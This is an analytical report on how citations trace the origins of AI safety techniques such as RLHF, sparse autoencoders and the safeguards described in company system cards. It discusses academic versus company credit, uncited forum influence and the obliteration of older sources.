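- **Two reinforcement learning tools.** John Schulman, a co-author of "Concrete Problems", helped write the papers on a training algorithm and on OpenAI's collection of test environments. Both are useful for almost any reinforcement learning project.
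- **DeepMind's 2015 Atari paper.** It counts as alignment work only because Shane Legg is one of its 19 authors. Moving this paper, Schulman's two and the inverse reinforcement learning paper to the academic side raises the share by people to 89%.
- **TensorFlow.** The list gives only the first author of the paper on this software. If any of the others qualifies, the share by people falls to 78%.

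The second rule's weakness is that it counts a good deal of company research as academic, such as DeepMind's 2016 paper on the game of Go. A full count by employer would require looking up everyone's affiliation at the time of writing, and would probably give universities a smaller share. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* also sorts by people, so its academic total excludes FHI and CHAI, two safety-focused research centres at universities.

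Most of this matters less than it seems, because the totals give a book on chess ratings the same weight as one of Akrour's papers. The 20 works that the related-work section presents as earlier attempts to learn from people's ratings, preferences or other feedback are more relevant. Of these, 18 are academic by place and all 20 by people. They include work on training a prosthesis controller, managing spoken dialogue and evolving pictures online, which fits with CSET finding reward learning among research on robots and people. The case that the basic method came from academia therefore holds under either rule.

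How the 2017 paper is labeled has a bigger effect on who gets the credit. It appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, so the first rule makes it academic. Its authors worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, so a rule based on employers makes it company research. They also cite concerns about misaligned AI as part of their reason for the work, so a rule based on motive makes it alignment research. People who accept every link in the citation trail could therefore still credit academia, companies or alignment research with the step from small experiments to deep reinforcement learning.

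### Who connected the method to alignment?

The 2017 paper's references don't show who first proposed learning from human preferences as a way to align advanced AI. Christiano and colleagues cite Akrour, Wilson and others for the method, and Nick Bostrom, Russell and "Concrete Problems" for concerns about misaligned AI. They connect the two without a citation, writing that communicating people's actual objectives to AI agents would be a significant step towards addressing those concerns.

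Christiano and his co-authors may have been the first to make the connection, or they may have taken it from a source they didn't cite. Christiano's earlier blog posts on learning from human judgement are an obvious candidate, but none of the 45 references is a blog or forum post. This is weak evidence about whether the posts mattered, since Christiano could have drawn on them without citing them. The posts' dates and contents, drafts of the paper, and his co-authors' recollections would be better evidence. The people who developed preference-based reinforcement learning may also have considered its use for advanced AI, which could be checked in their papers.

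The references also don't show whether RLHF would have appeared without the alignment community. The best clue is a 2019 paper by Böhm and colleagues, none of whom wrote any of the four papers in the trail. Ziegler and colleagues describe it as concurrent work that also learned a reward function from human evaluations of summaries and optimised it with reinforcement learning. The move from games to language therefore didn't depend on OpenAI alone. But Böhm's team may have drawn on Christiano's 2017 paper. If so, both projects might have been delayed without Christiano's team, although the absence of Ziegler's would have changed little. The first thing to check would be Böhm's reference list, though a missing citation wouldn't prove independence.

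Companies also had a commercial reason to do something similar. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that companies commonly train models on human data to make them work well for a particular use, but say the purpose of their own work was to advance the alignment of general-purpose AI. A company with no interest in alignment would still have wanted a chatbot that followed instructions. It seems fairly likely that such a company would eventually have trained its models on people's ratings, but we can't tell from the reference lists how much later.

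## Do AI companies' documents cite the work they use?

The safeguards in current models are harder to trace than RLHF because companies mostly describe them in system cards and blog posts. Companies publish these on their own websites, without the conference reviewers who can ask for citations to earlier work that a paper has missed.

Companies also withhold some details on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has an appendix on dots, a set of always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI describes its account of the safeguards there as a public summary of an internal report, which contains further details that could help attackers. Anthropic links to a Risk Report from August 2026 whose file name starts with "Redacted". The hidden passages may credit earlier research, but they more likely describe how the safeguards work.

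### References in two system cards

OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, Anthropic had released its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. The counts below are original to this report. A work counts as a company's own if only that company's staff seem to have written it, and as an outside paper otherwise.

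| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the count covers | The numbered reference list | Links on the first 13 pages |
| Company's own work | 6 | 15 |
| Papers with outside authors | 7 | 0 |
| Other people's forum or blog posts | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 15 |

The two columns aren't directly comparable because Anthropic's table of contents doesn't list a reference section, so the second column counts links in the summary and introduction instead. These links go to 12 different addresses, all Anthropic's, but several are for policies or products that nobody would expect an outsider to have written. Later chapters report results on outside tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam, and may well link to them. The opening pages of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model released in June, contain five links, all to Anthropic.

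OpenAI's list doesn't give authors' employers, so sorting the papers into OpenAI's own and outside work partly depends on recognising names. Two papers on models' written reasoning appear to have both OpenAI and outside authors. Counting both as OpenAI's would change the split from 6 OpenAI and 7 outside papers to 8 and 5.

The subjects of the references matter more than this split. Seven of the 13 describe benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. Two are about OpenAI's work in healthcare, and only four are about safety techniques. All five papers that seem to come entirely from outside OpenAI describe benchmarks. A citation graph that included this card would therefore link Astra to the people who created its benchmarks, but not directly to the early papers on adversarial examples, even though OpenAI describes using adversarial training.

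The system card can still help with tracing. OpenAI attributes its adversarial training to GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it described in a 2026 preprint. This is a self-citation, but the preprint is a research paper with its own references to follow. The other three safety references are about monitoring a model's written reasoning, and one of them has Yoshua Bengio, a university researcher, among its first few authors. For both techniques, citations can be followed beyond the system card, as long as the database includes the card.

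### Safeguards without a source

GPT-Red is the only numbered reference that OpenAI cites in the card's opening sections, up to and including the one on prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads), and in the appendix on dots. Those sections also describe the following safeguards without a numbered source:

- Safe completions, which are responses that stay within OpenAI's policies even when the request is harmful.
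- "Safety context", which combines warning signs from several conversations.
- Stricter limits for users under 18.
- Monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools.
- Encryption of saved copies of the model.
- Auto-review, in which a second model checks certain commands before they run.

Some of these may have sources in ordinary web links. For example, OpenAI's *Safety Overview*, a web version of the card's opening, links the number of coding tasks in a simulation to a web page. A database that reads only the numbered list will miss such links.

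Some of the missing sources also don't matter much. Encryption needs no citation, and the limits for teenagers are largely a policy choice. The missing sources for auto-review and the monitoring system matter more, because the idea of having one model check another's actions could plausibly have come from several places, and the card doesn't indicate which.

The Anthropic cards have similar gaps. In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic lists its protections against chemical and biological misuse: real-time classifiers, controls on who can be exempted from them, a bug bounty, rapid responses to jailbreaks, and security against model theft. The only document it links to in that discussion is its own Risk Report. In the Fable card, Anthropic mentions that it hires crowd workers to improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". "Preference selection" presumably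 refers to RLHF, but Anthropic cites no source for it there.

Anthropic explains that a system card is meant to discuss a new model and how it changes the company's assessment of risk. Readers who want to know whether the model is dangerous don't need a history of preference learning, so it would be unfair to treat missing citations as a claim of originality. But in a citation graph built from these documents, a safeguard with no references looks the same as one with no predecessors.

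There also seems to be little pressure to add missing citations later. OpenAI's change log lists six updates to the Astra card in September 2026. They correct scores, clarify the alignment tests and add appendices, but none mentions a missing source.

### Papers with company funding

Companies also fund papers that go through peer review, and these are easier to study in bulk. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, concentrating on 2018 to 2022. According to the papers' acknowledgements, about 10% had money from a company, 51% had only public or non-profit funding, and the rest declared none.

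To measure how much each group favours its own work, they used a score that amounts to:

insularity = share of the group's references that go to the group − average share that the funding groups give it

Company-funded papers scored 2%, so they cited one another slightly more than average. Gnewuch and colleagues report higher scores for the other two groups, which makes company-funded papers the least insular of the three by this measure, although the paper's full title refers to "greater insularity".

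However, the score is a difference between percentages, so it is hard to use for comparing a small group with a large one. Suppose, with invented figures, that company-funded papers get 10% of references on average and 12% from one another, while publicly funded papers get 50% on average and 55% from one another. The public group scores higher, 5 against 2, even though its papers cite one another only a tenth more than average and company-funded papers do so a fifth more. The result shows a modest preference for company-funded work, but it doesn't show which group is the most inward-looking.

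The difference in recency is also small. The average reference was 4.79 years old in company-funded papers, 4.92 in those with other funding and 5.03 in unfunded papers, a range of about three months. However, Gnewuch and colleagues found that the typical reference in company-funded papers got younger between 2018 and 2022.

We can learn little from these figures about the documents that describe safeguards. The study grouped papers by who funded them, not by who employed their authors, so a paper by company staff with no funder to thank could count as unfunded. The version of Scopus used for the study also lacked NeurIPS, where Christiano and colleagues published their 2017 paper on human preferences. Every conference paper in the sample had been peer reviewed. Company-funded papers fell from 11% of the total in 2020 to 9% in 2022, and Gnewuch and colleagues suspect that companies are moving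 to preprints and their own websites, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4 report. The study therefore covers the company-backed research most likely to have a proper reference list.

The study found that company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for those with none. One reason may be that companies supply widely used tools. Gnewuch and colleagues give the example of the paper introducing PyTorch, a software library created by Meta. Like a survey, such a paper could easily end up on a main path, even if researchers cited it only because they used the software.

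### Older work that drops off the list

Early sources also go missing from the wider research literature. *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023) examined 71,500 papers on language processing from 1990 to 2021 to find out how far good older work was being forgotten. According to the summary of earlier studies in *Citation Amnesia* (2024), a follow-up covering 20 fields, language researchers cited increasingly old papers until 2014. The trend then reversed, and papers from 2017 to 2019 cited less old work than those from 2010 to 2014.

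Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, found the same thing across AI. They analysed about 300,000 preprints from 15 fields, and in the AI subfields the average age of a reference fell from over 12 years in 2013 to under 7 in 2022. They think this happened because these fields now produce new knowledge at ever shorter intervals, not because of a bias against old papers particular to language researchers.

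A simple model shows how fast growth could lower the average age of a field's references even if no one neglects older work. Suppose a field's output grows continuously at a rate g per year, and authors pick their references at random from everything published so far. The average reference is then 1/g years old, which is ten years if g is 10% and five years if g is 20%. Authors in the faster-growing field cite younger papers because more of the literature is recent. Real authors don't choose at random, so the model doesn't rule out that they also forget older work.

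Either way, the effect on someone tracing a safeguard is much the same. Early sources disappear from recent reference lists, as Akrour's and Knox's papers did from later work on RLHF, so finding them takes more steps, each of which can fail. Companies cite slightly newer work than others do, but this three-month gap between funding groups matters far less than the fall of more than five years in the age of references across AI.

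### Who discovered what inside the network?

The argument over neglected sources has been especially heated in interpretability. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the procedures a neural network has learned, much as an engineer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how its researchers formed a separate community from the language researchers who had been studying the internals of language models since at least 2016.

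Chris Olah coined the name "mechanistic interpretability" at OpenAI, where he and others began publishing a series of blog posts in 2020 about neural networks that process images. Some of them moved to Anthropic and switched to language models in 2021. Many who joined this research came from outside language processing, or outside machine learning altogether, and often worried that AI could threaten human existence. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results outside academic venues, so they and language-processing researchers had few chances to notice each other's work.

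Language researchers complained that the newcomers were ignoring earlier work when they began publishing at conferences. Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov wrote that a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others had failed to engage with a large body of research from the previous five years.

Probing is the part of this dispute most relevant to current safeguards, because some of Astra's safeguards use probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, language researchers were using probes by 2016 to find out what information about grammar and meaning models encoded. Astra's classifiers plausibly derive from this research, but OpenAI's post on them has no references that would confirm it.

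Activation patching is a clearer example of misplaced credit. A researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies some internal activity from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. If it does, that part of the network probably helps produce the behaviour. Neel Nanda's popular 2022 guide to the field attributed the technique to a paper from the same year known as ROME. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two other teams, led by Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger, had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Newcomers who trust the guide will cite ROME, which makes it look even more like the origin. Saphra and Wiegreffe also observe that popular tutorials often start their history of language models in 2021 or 2022, which would spread this kind of error.

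Stephen Casper has made a similar complaint from within AI safety. His 12-post series, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, argues that interpretability research should produce tools engineers can use. In the fifth post, *EIS V*, he accuses safety researchers of reinventing or renaming existing ideas. In the discussion that followed, he explained that his main objection was to the confusion and redundant work he thought the separate vocabulary had caused, rather than to missing references.

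Casper argued that understanding a network's mechanisms requires program synthesis (the automatic writing of programs) or related techniques, which have long histories. One commenter found this possible but far from obvious, and called the charge of reinvention "far too strong". The commenter also thought that a deep understanding of small mechanisms could prove useful in unpredictable ways. People who disagree about whether two fields are solving the same problem will also disagree about whether one should have cited the other.

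Olah's original aim supports this defence up to a point. In 2020 the standard way to interpret an image model was to highlight the pixels that affected its answer, and he chose the word "mechanistic" to distinguish his work from that. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that the approach was new in computer vision, but argue that in language processing its goals and methods directly continued existing work. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that defenders of the mechanistic approach believed their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. This may be true of some results. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the discovery of induction heads, pairs of components that work together to continue a repeated pattern, with going beyond earlier studies of single components, though a paper that improves on earlier work may still need to cite it.

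Independent rediscovery is a better defence for omitting the older papers, at least when the aim is to trace where a technique came from. If the mechanistic researchers didn't know about those papers, they didn't draw on them, and a reference list without them is accurate. Language researchers would still have priority, but the new work wouldn't depend on theirs. Adding a reference later to satisfy a reviewer would make the record less accurate, because it would suggest an influence that never existed.

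It is hard to show that a discovery was independent. A researcher who never read the 2016 papers on probing may still have learned the method from a colleague, or from software written by someone who had read them. The technique would then have an academic source that the researcher couldn't have named, and neither a missing reference nor a sincere claim of ignorance rules this out.

Another reply is that the gap is closing. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that established language researchers now often speak at mechanistic interpretability meetings, and that people from the newer community increasingly submit to general machine learning conferences. They mostly avoid specialised language-processing venues, though, where reviewers would be most likely to recognise a neglected forerunner. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from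 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, alignment organisations and universities, and Casper is one of them. Writing a paper together gives people a chance to learn about each other's sources, but a mixed list of authors doesn't prove that the older work is now cited where it should be. Showing that would require comparing the reference lists of papers on the same topic from before and after the two groups began to mix.

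Such a comparison would also help show how common the problem was. Saphra and Wiegreffe rely mainly on examples and social media posts, and they don't count how many papers left out relevant work. They also aren't neutral, because their own earlier research is part of the literature they consider neglected. But the activation patching case doesn't depend on their judgement, because anyone can check the dates of the papers.

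### What firms cite and what they use

The most direct test would be to ask people at a company which research they used, then compare their answers with the company's citations. Roach and Cohen (2013) did this for patents in *Lens or Prism?* Economists often use a firm's patent references to estimate how much it learned from public research, such as university work. Roach and Cohen matched patents to survey answers about individual research and development labs to check this estimate against the labs' own accounts.

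"Lens or Prism?" (Roach and Cohen, 2013) found that patent citations reflected published knowledge but missed much of what firms learned through private contacts and contracts with researchers, as well as knowledge they used in their own basic research. Relying on these citations could lead economists to substantially underestimate how much public research had helped firms. References to papers and other non-patent documents were a better guide than references to earlier patents.

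System cards probably leave out more than patents do. US patent applicants are legally required to disclose relevant earlier work they know about, and patent examiners can add references. AI companies have no such duty when they write system cards. But patent applicants also have legal and strategic reasons to cite or avoid certain documents, which AI safety teams mostly lack, so the size of the error in patent citations can't simply be applied to system cards.

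The Astra card has the same kind of omission. OpenAI describes working with Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks on AI systems, to test the model's resistance to prompt injection, but the reference list credits nothing to Gray Swan. Anthropic likewise mentions outside testing by METR, a group that evaluates advanced models, in the summary of its Fable card. Although testing a safeguard isn't the same as inventing it, a tester who finds a weakness may also suggest how to fix it, which a citation graph would not record.

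A survey like the one Roach and Cohen used would need to ask AI companies' safety staff, one safeguard at a time, what they had read, whose code they had started from, and whom they had talked to. Their answers would have problems too, since people forget where they got an idea and may prefer to remember it as their own. But the survey could turn up sources that system cards would not reveal, such as a contractor's suggestion or a colleague's old code.

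## How much influence passes through forums, blogs and conversation uncited?

A technique can owe a good deal to a forum post or a conversation without any sign of it in a citation graph. This happens in three ways:

- Uncited use: an author draws on a post and leaves it out of the references.
- A dropped link: the author does cite the post, but the database has no record of it, so the reference leads nowhere.
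- Undocumented influence: the idea travels through a conversation, a mentor or someone's change of job, and leaves no document to cite.

More careful authors would reduce uncited use, and databases with wider coverage would restore dropped links. Neither would help with undocumented influence.

AI safety probably has all of these problems. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes web forums and career advice as parts of the same online community-building, so the people who circulate an idea may also help its readers find jobs and mentors. Someone who reads a post and then works with its author learns the idea from both, but a reference can record only the reading.

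Academics often get the community's ideas second-hand. In *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a doctoral student in Amsterdam observes that academics mostly read work that is at least on arXiv and recommends putting the best forum insights into a form they will see. An academic who learns of an idea from the resulting preprint will naturally cite the preprint. Citations then lead back to the forum only if the preprint cites the post and the database keeps the link. A commenter on the same post, who admits to having little data, claims that people in effective altruism have long been unaware of academic safety research such as the University of York's work on autonomous systems.

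### A technique that passed through a forum

Sparse autoencoders make a good test case because their developers wrote down much of what they took from one another. Interpretability researchers use them to break a language model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. Single artificial neurons are often poor units for this purpose. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (meaningful properties of its input) than it has neurons by giving each one its own combination of neurons.

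A sparse autoencoder tries to find those combinations. The version used by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, takes a list of the model's internal activations, x, and computes:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of M is a candidate feature, the numbers in c give the strength of each feature, b is a learned adjustment, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from the features. Training adjusts M and b to minimise:

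‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The term with α penalises the sum of the strengths in c, which pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each x from only a few features.

Conjecture, an AI safety company, published the interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* on the Alignment Forum in December 2022. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge generated artificial data from known features, then checked whether an autoencoder could recover them. To their slight surprise, it could. Their results on a real language model were inconclusive, but they published anyway so that others could start using the method.

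Two fuller papers followed within weeks of each other in autumn 2023. Cunningham's team applied the method to small open language models and found the features easier to interpret than those from several other techniques, though the advantage nearly disappeared in the final layer. Bricken's team at Anthropic applied it to a one-layer model, splitting 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features.

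The three documents cite the following earlier work for the problem and the method:

| Document | Form | Earlier work cited |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture's report | Forum post | Olshausen and Field; Anthropic on superposition (2022) |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Preprint, later a conference paper | Olshausen and Field; Anthropic on superposition (2022); Yun and colleagues (2021); Conjecture's report |
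| Bricken and colleagues | Page on an Anthropic website | Anthropic on superposition (2022); Yun and colleagues (2021); Conjecture's report; Cunningham and colleagues |

In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field described sparse coding as a possible account of how the brain's visual cortex works. Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, later applied a related technique to a language model. The report and Cunningham's paper cite different papers by Olshausen and Field, which the table treats as one source.

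Both 2023 papers cite the forum post and credit it generously. Cunningham and colleagues write that they are "building on" it and that it motivated their work. Bricken and colleagues say its authors deserve credit for focusing on sparse autoencoders when Anthropic was still exploring them as one of several options.

The database is a bigger problem. One limited to journal articles, conference papers and preprints would hold neither the forum post nor Anthropic's web page, and would keep only three of the table's ten links: those from Cunningham's paper to Olshausen and Field, to Yun, and to Anthropic's 2022 paper, which is also a preprint. Because that graph would omit the post Cunningham's team says it built on, the team would seem to have taken the method straight from academic research.

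By our count, Cunningham's reference list has 28 entries, five of which appear only as web publications: Conjecture's report, three pages from Anthropic's interpretability team, and OpenAI's account of how to score features automatically. The share of references lost can badly understate the damage. Here it is only 18%, but the five include the direct source of the method and the source of the test that the team used to show it worked.

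Some databases keep an unmatched reference as searchable text, but searching works only if the details agree. Cunningham's reference list dates the forum post to 2023, while *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) dates it to 2022. Cunningham's own paper also appears under different details. The conference version has the same title as the preprint but lists Huben first, so it becomes Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), and the author named Logan Riggs in the preprint is listed as Logan Smith. Software that fails to merge the two versions will split their citations between two entries in the citation graph.

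### Did Anthropic get there independently?

In their Anthropic paper, Bricken and colleagues describe the forum work as an independent investigation prompted by Anthropic's 2022 paper on superposition, but there was some contact. Conjecture thanked Trenton Bricken, later the first author of the Anthropic paper, for comments on its report. The report's appendix also tests a finding from a 2022 paper by Bricken and others, that autoencoders trained on noisy data learn sparse features. By June 2023, Bricken had replicated some of Conjecture's results, according to *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a forum post about another replication. Anthropic's author contributions statement credits Bricken with first implementing sparse autoencoders for its project and arguing for their use.

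Bricken may have brought the method from Conjecture to Anthropic, or may already have had the idea and even encouraged Conjecture to pursue it. The date of Bricken's first experiment would help settle this, but Anthropic's statement doesn't include it. Many members of Anthropic's team also tried sparse autoencoders and older methods on toy problems. They chose the autoencoder partly because it could handle very large datasets, and partly because they feared that a more powerful method might recover features the language model couldn't use. Those reasons could well have led them to it without Conjecture's help.

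The contact continued after the report. Anthropic's paper thanks four of the five people who wrote Cunningham's paper for detailed comments, and Cunningham's paper thanks Adam Jermyn, one of Anthropic's core contributors, for feedback on earlier versions. The work in the two papers seems better described as "parallel", a word Anthropic's paper uses, than as "independent".

Sharkey, the only person who worked on both the forum report and Cunningham's paper, later estimated that the report had brought this line of research forward by 0.1 to 4 months. Authors rarely make such estimates about their own work. The top of the range is 40 times the bottom, and Sharkey may not be an impartial judge, but even four months is a modest claim. If the estimate is right, the post was a source of the technique, but the research would have been delayed by only a few months at most without it.

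Neither 2023 team claims to have invented the mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues call their problem equivalent to sparse dictionary learning, which they trace to Olshausen and Field. Bricken and colleagues also list earlier work on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. One of those papers, by Subramanian and colleagues, had already used a sparse autoencoder. Neither the forum report nor Cunningham's paper mentions that paper. So the basic tool and at least one application of it to language predate the forum post. The post contributed a demonstration that a very simple version might solve the superposition problem, and an invitation to try it.

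How much sparse autoencoders reveal about a model is less clear than it seemed in 2023. The technique was popular by January 2025, but *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* reports broadly similar quality scores for trained models and models with random weights. A random model has learned nothing, so the scores may partly reflect patterns in the text fed into it. Anthropic's team had already seen a sign of this in an automated test, where features from a randomised model had a higher median score than those from the real one, apparently because many of them responded to a single word or word fragment and were trivial to describe. When people did the scoring, the real model's features scored higher.

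### Reading papers for what their authors used

The sparse autoencoder case makes citations look like a more reliable record of influence than they are. Its history can be told in such detail only because the people involved cited one another and published so much about their work. If Cunningham's team had taken the method from the forum without crediting it, the later papers would probably seem to have come from academic research and Anthropic's ideas.

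To find uncited borrowing, someone has to read a paper, work out what its authors must have used, and compare that with the reference list. In *Problems of citation analysis*, MacRoberts and MacRoberts (2010) studied articles in biogeography, the study of where species live, on the principle that an article's influences can only be determined from its content. They found that most of the influence on the articles went uncited.

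An article can cite only a small share of the sources it used. In an invented example, a botanist maps a fern's range from forty local plant surveys, using one statistical method, and cites the method and two of the surveys. The reference list covers three of the 41 sources, or about 7%, although a knowledgeable reader can tell from the map that the botanist needed the other surveys. However, authors may be more careful to cite their main sources than their minor ones.

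MacRoberts and MacRoberts also found a pattern in the omissions. Authors cited some types of influential article and left out others, and they made extensive use of work that hardly anyone cites. This pattern may matter more than the overall amount left out, because a larger sample doesn't correct it. If a set of safety papers drew on 50 academic works and 50 forum posts, but cited 80% of the academic works and only 20% of the posts, 40 of the 50 references would be academic. Academia would appear to have supplied 80% of the sources instead of half. These numbers are invented too, since there doesn't seem to be a study of this kind for AI safety.

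The biogeography result shouldn't be applied directly to machine learning, because plant surveys and forum posts are different sorts of source, and machine learning has its own customs about when to cite a dataset or a piece of software. Expert readers can detect uncited use of a work, but they will miss any influence that left no mark on the text, including most conversations. They may also disagree over whether an author used a particular work or just drew on common knowledge in the field.

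M. H. and B. R. MacRoberts began criticising citation analysis in the 1980s. Among other things, they objected to using citations to test the Ortega hypothesis, the idea that science advances through the small contributions of many ordinary researchers. Citations can't test this fairly if people use ordinary researchers' work without citing it. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman replied to them in *Citation analysis and the complex problem of intellectual influence* (1987), which opens with a line from Francis Bacon: "No man knoweth how he came to the knowledge which he hath obtained."

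Bacon's line is awkward for both sides of that dispute. If researchers don't know where their knowledge came from, even honest ones will give incomplete references. But a critic who tries to reconstruct their influences from the text has less evidence than the researchers had.

### Ideas too successful to cite

An idea can become such common knowledge that authors use it without thinking of it as belonging to anyone, and stop citing its source. Zuckerman cites an early essay by Eugene Garfield on this "obliteration phenomenon" in science, which sociologists also call obliteration by incorporation.

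Cunningham's team trained its autoencoders with Adam, a standard method for adjusting a network's weights, and compared them with principal component analysis and independent component analysis, two older ways of breaking data into parts. The paper's reference list has no source for any of the three, but it does have a 1975 source for ReLU, so whether a standard tool gets cited depends partly on the habits of whoever writes the paper.

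Citations can fall even while use grows. Suppose 100 papers a year use a new method and 80 of them cite its source. Years later, 10,000 papers a year use it, but only 50 cite the source. Use has risen a hundredfold, but someone counting citations would think interest was fading. A less successful method of the same age could easily have more citations, because readers would still need to be told what it was.

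The oldest and most successful ideas are usually the first to disappear from citations, because they have had more time to enter textbooks and software and people have had more reason to include them. Transformer notes that university researchers formalised many of the basic processes by which AI systems learn, including backpropagation (the standard way of working out how to change each weight in a network) and reinforcement learning. Almost every safeguard that involves training a neural network depends on backpropagation, but a developer describing such a safeguard would hardly think of citing the work behind backpropagation.

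Papers can also leave out an idea's origin and cite only the later work that introduced it to a new audience. The 2025 paper on random models opens by describing sparse autoencoders as a popular tool and cites four works, all from 2022 or 2023. These include Conjecture's forum post but not Olshausen and Field's work. A reader who followed only those four references would begin the history with Anthropic and the alignment community, and would have to go back another step to find sparse coding.

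So missing citations don't always favour academia. The sources lost through forums and conversation are mostly recent, and in AI safety they often come from the alignment community. Obliteration mostly removes older sources, which tend to be academic. The two biases oppose each other, but they affect different parts of a technique's history, so it makes little sense to add them up. For sparse autoencoders, a citation count could omit both the academics who developed the mathematics and the forum authors who showed that it might work on superposition, leaving the credit with whoever published in between.

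### Recovering the missing sources

Most of the evidence of contact between Conjecture, Anthropic and Cunningham's team came from acknowledgements. These can also show help that references would not record. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so the people who replicated its artificial-data results in June 2023 needed other help. They thanked Sharkey for answering questions and Pierre Peigne for some of the code that generated the data.

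But authors rarely explain in their acknowledgements how each person helped. Anthropic's paper thanks Olshausen and 14 other people for comments. Olshausen may have passed on insights from decades of work on sparse coding or suggested a few changes of wording. Authors also tend to thank people who read a draft, which leaves out anyone who supplied the idea earlier.

Links between posts are a partial substitute for a citation index. A list below Conjecture's report shows what links to it, which by an original count is 28 posts and eight comments. Four of the posts are listed twice because they appeared on two forums, so there are 24 different posts. Judging by their titles, 18 are research or explanations of research, including two replications. The other six include a job advertisement, a weekly newsletter and the results of a vote, so a link is no better proof of dependence than a reference.

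The list also omits both of the 2023 papers, because it covers only forums. The forum and a database of papers each have links that the other lacks, so anyone who wants the full set has to merge them, matching authors who may use a nickname in one and a surname in the other. Even the merged set would omit any source that a writer chose not to mention. A map of similar wording, like the one that placed forum posts and papers together, might suggest where to look for those sources.

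Comments are even harder to trace. In a comment on the report, Sharkey warned that the α penalty probably makes a sparse autoencoder underestimate how strong each feature is, and mentioned that people had observed this in private correspondence. A reader replied with an example in which the true value is 2 and the loss is (2 − x)² + x, which is lowest at x = 1.5. The reader had thought this kind of penalty was exactly what sparse reconstruction needed. Anyone who later designed a better penalty might have got the idea from the comment or the correspondence, and few authors would think to cite either.

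Interviews can uncover conversations that left no record, provided people remember them correctly. Sharkey credited Logan Smith with finding a mistake in how Conjecture's report scaled its penalty, but added "iirc" (if I recall correctly). Another commenter had apparently taken the report for a reproduction of Anthropic's results, which came out about ten months later, and admitted confusing the order of the papers when someone pointed this out. Since even someone reviewing the report can make this mistake, interviewers should check every remembered sequence against dated documents.

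*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) presents interviews conducted from March 2023 to February 2024 with people in the field. The interviewer asked them to answer from their own model of the world and avoid deferring to others' opinions. That is a sensible way to find out what people think about AI risk, but a study of influence would need to ask whose views they had adopted and when. It would also need to ask everyone the same questions, including people at rival teams, whereas the questions in these interviews changed gradually in response to feedback and their wording varied.

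Career records can help identify people to interview. Sharkey worked on the forum report at Conjecture and had moved to Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation, by the time Cunningham's paper appeared. Sharkey supervised that project, and Cunningham also credits the mentoring programme MATS with a lot of help. These records would have revealed a connection between the report and the paper even without a citation to the forum. However, they wouldn't have shown what Sharkey passed on, and a small field has too many such connections. A team of five, each with twenty former colleagues and mentors, has up to a hundred people who might have given it the idea.

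## How often is a citation a courtesy rather than a debt?

A courtesy citation is a reference that an author gives for politeness, context or persuasion, without depending on the cited work. Such citations appear to be common, so someone tracing a safety technique can't assume that every citation marks a debt. Estimates of the share of weak references range from a fifth to more than four fifths, depending on who judged them and what they counted as a debt.

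### Debt and persuasion

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of citation as repaying a debt. Scientists give their findings away by publishing them, and in return other scientists acknowledge what they use. References also guide readers to sources, but Merton wrote that their moral purpose is "to repay intellectual debts in the only form in which this can be done". According to *Citation Analysis*, Nicolaisen's review of theories of citing, Merton believed that scientific training and peer review make authors generally cite what they use. If he was right, a reference list is a fairly good record of where a paper's ideas came from.

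Nigel Gilbert argued in *Referencing as Persuasion* (1977) that authors choose references to convince their readers. They cite papers their audience already considers important and correct, and may cite a respected paper for its "reflected glory" even if it has little to do with their own. Bruno Latour, another sociologist of science, suspected that many cited articles might be "there just for display". On this account, a reference list mostly shows whom the authors expected their readers to respect.

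Nicolaisen describes several tests of the persuasion account, and most of them count against its stronger versions. Howard White found that authors cite people at every level of reputation and, if anything, slightly prefer the less eminent. Moed and Garfield reasoned that authors with room for only a few references would keep the kind that mattered most to them. In all four fields they examined, papers with shorter reference lists cited proportionally fewer authoritative works, so prestige didn't seem to be the main motive. However, papers with short lists may differ in subject or type, in which case the comparison doesn't show which references an author would cut.

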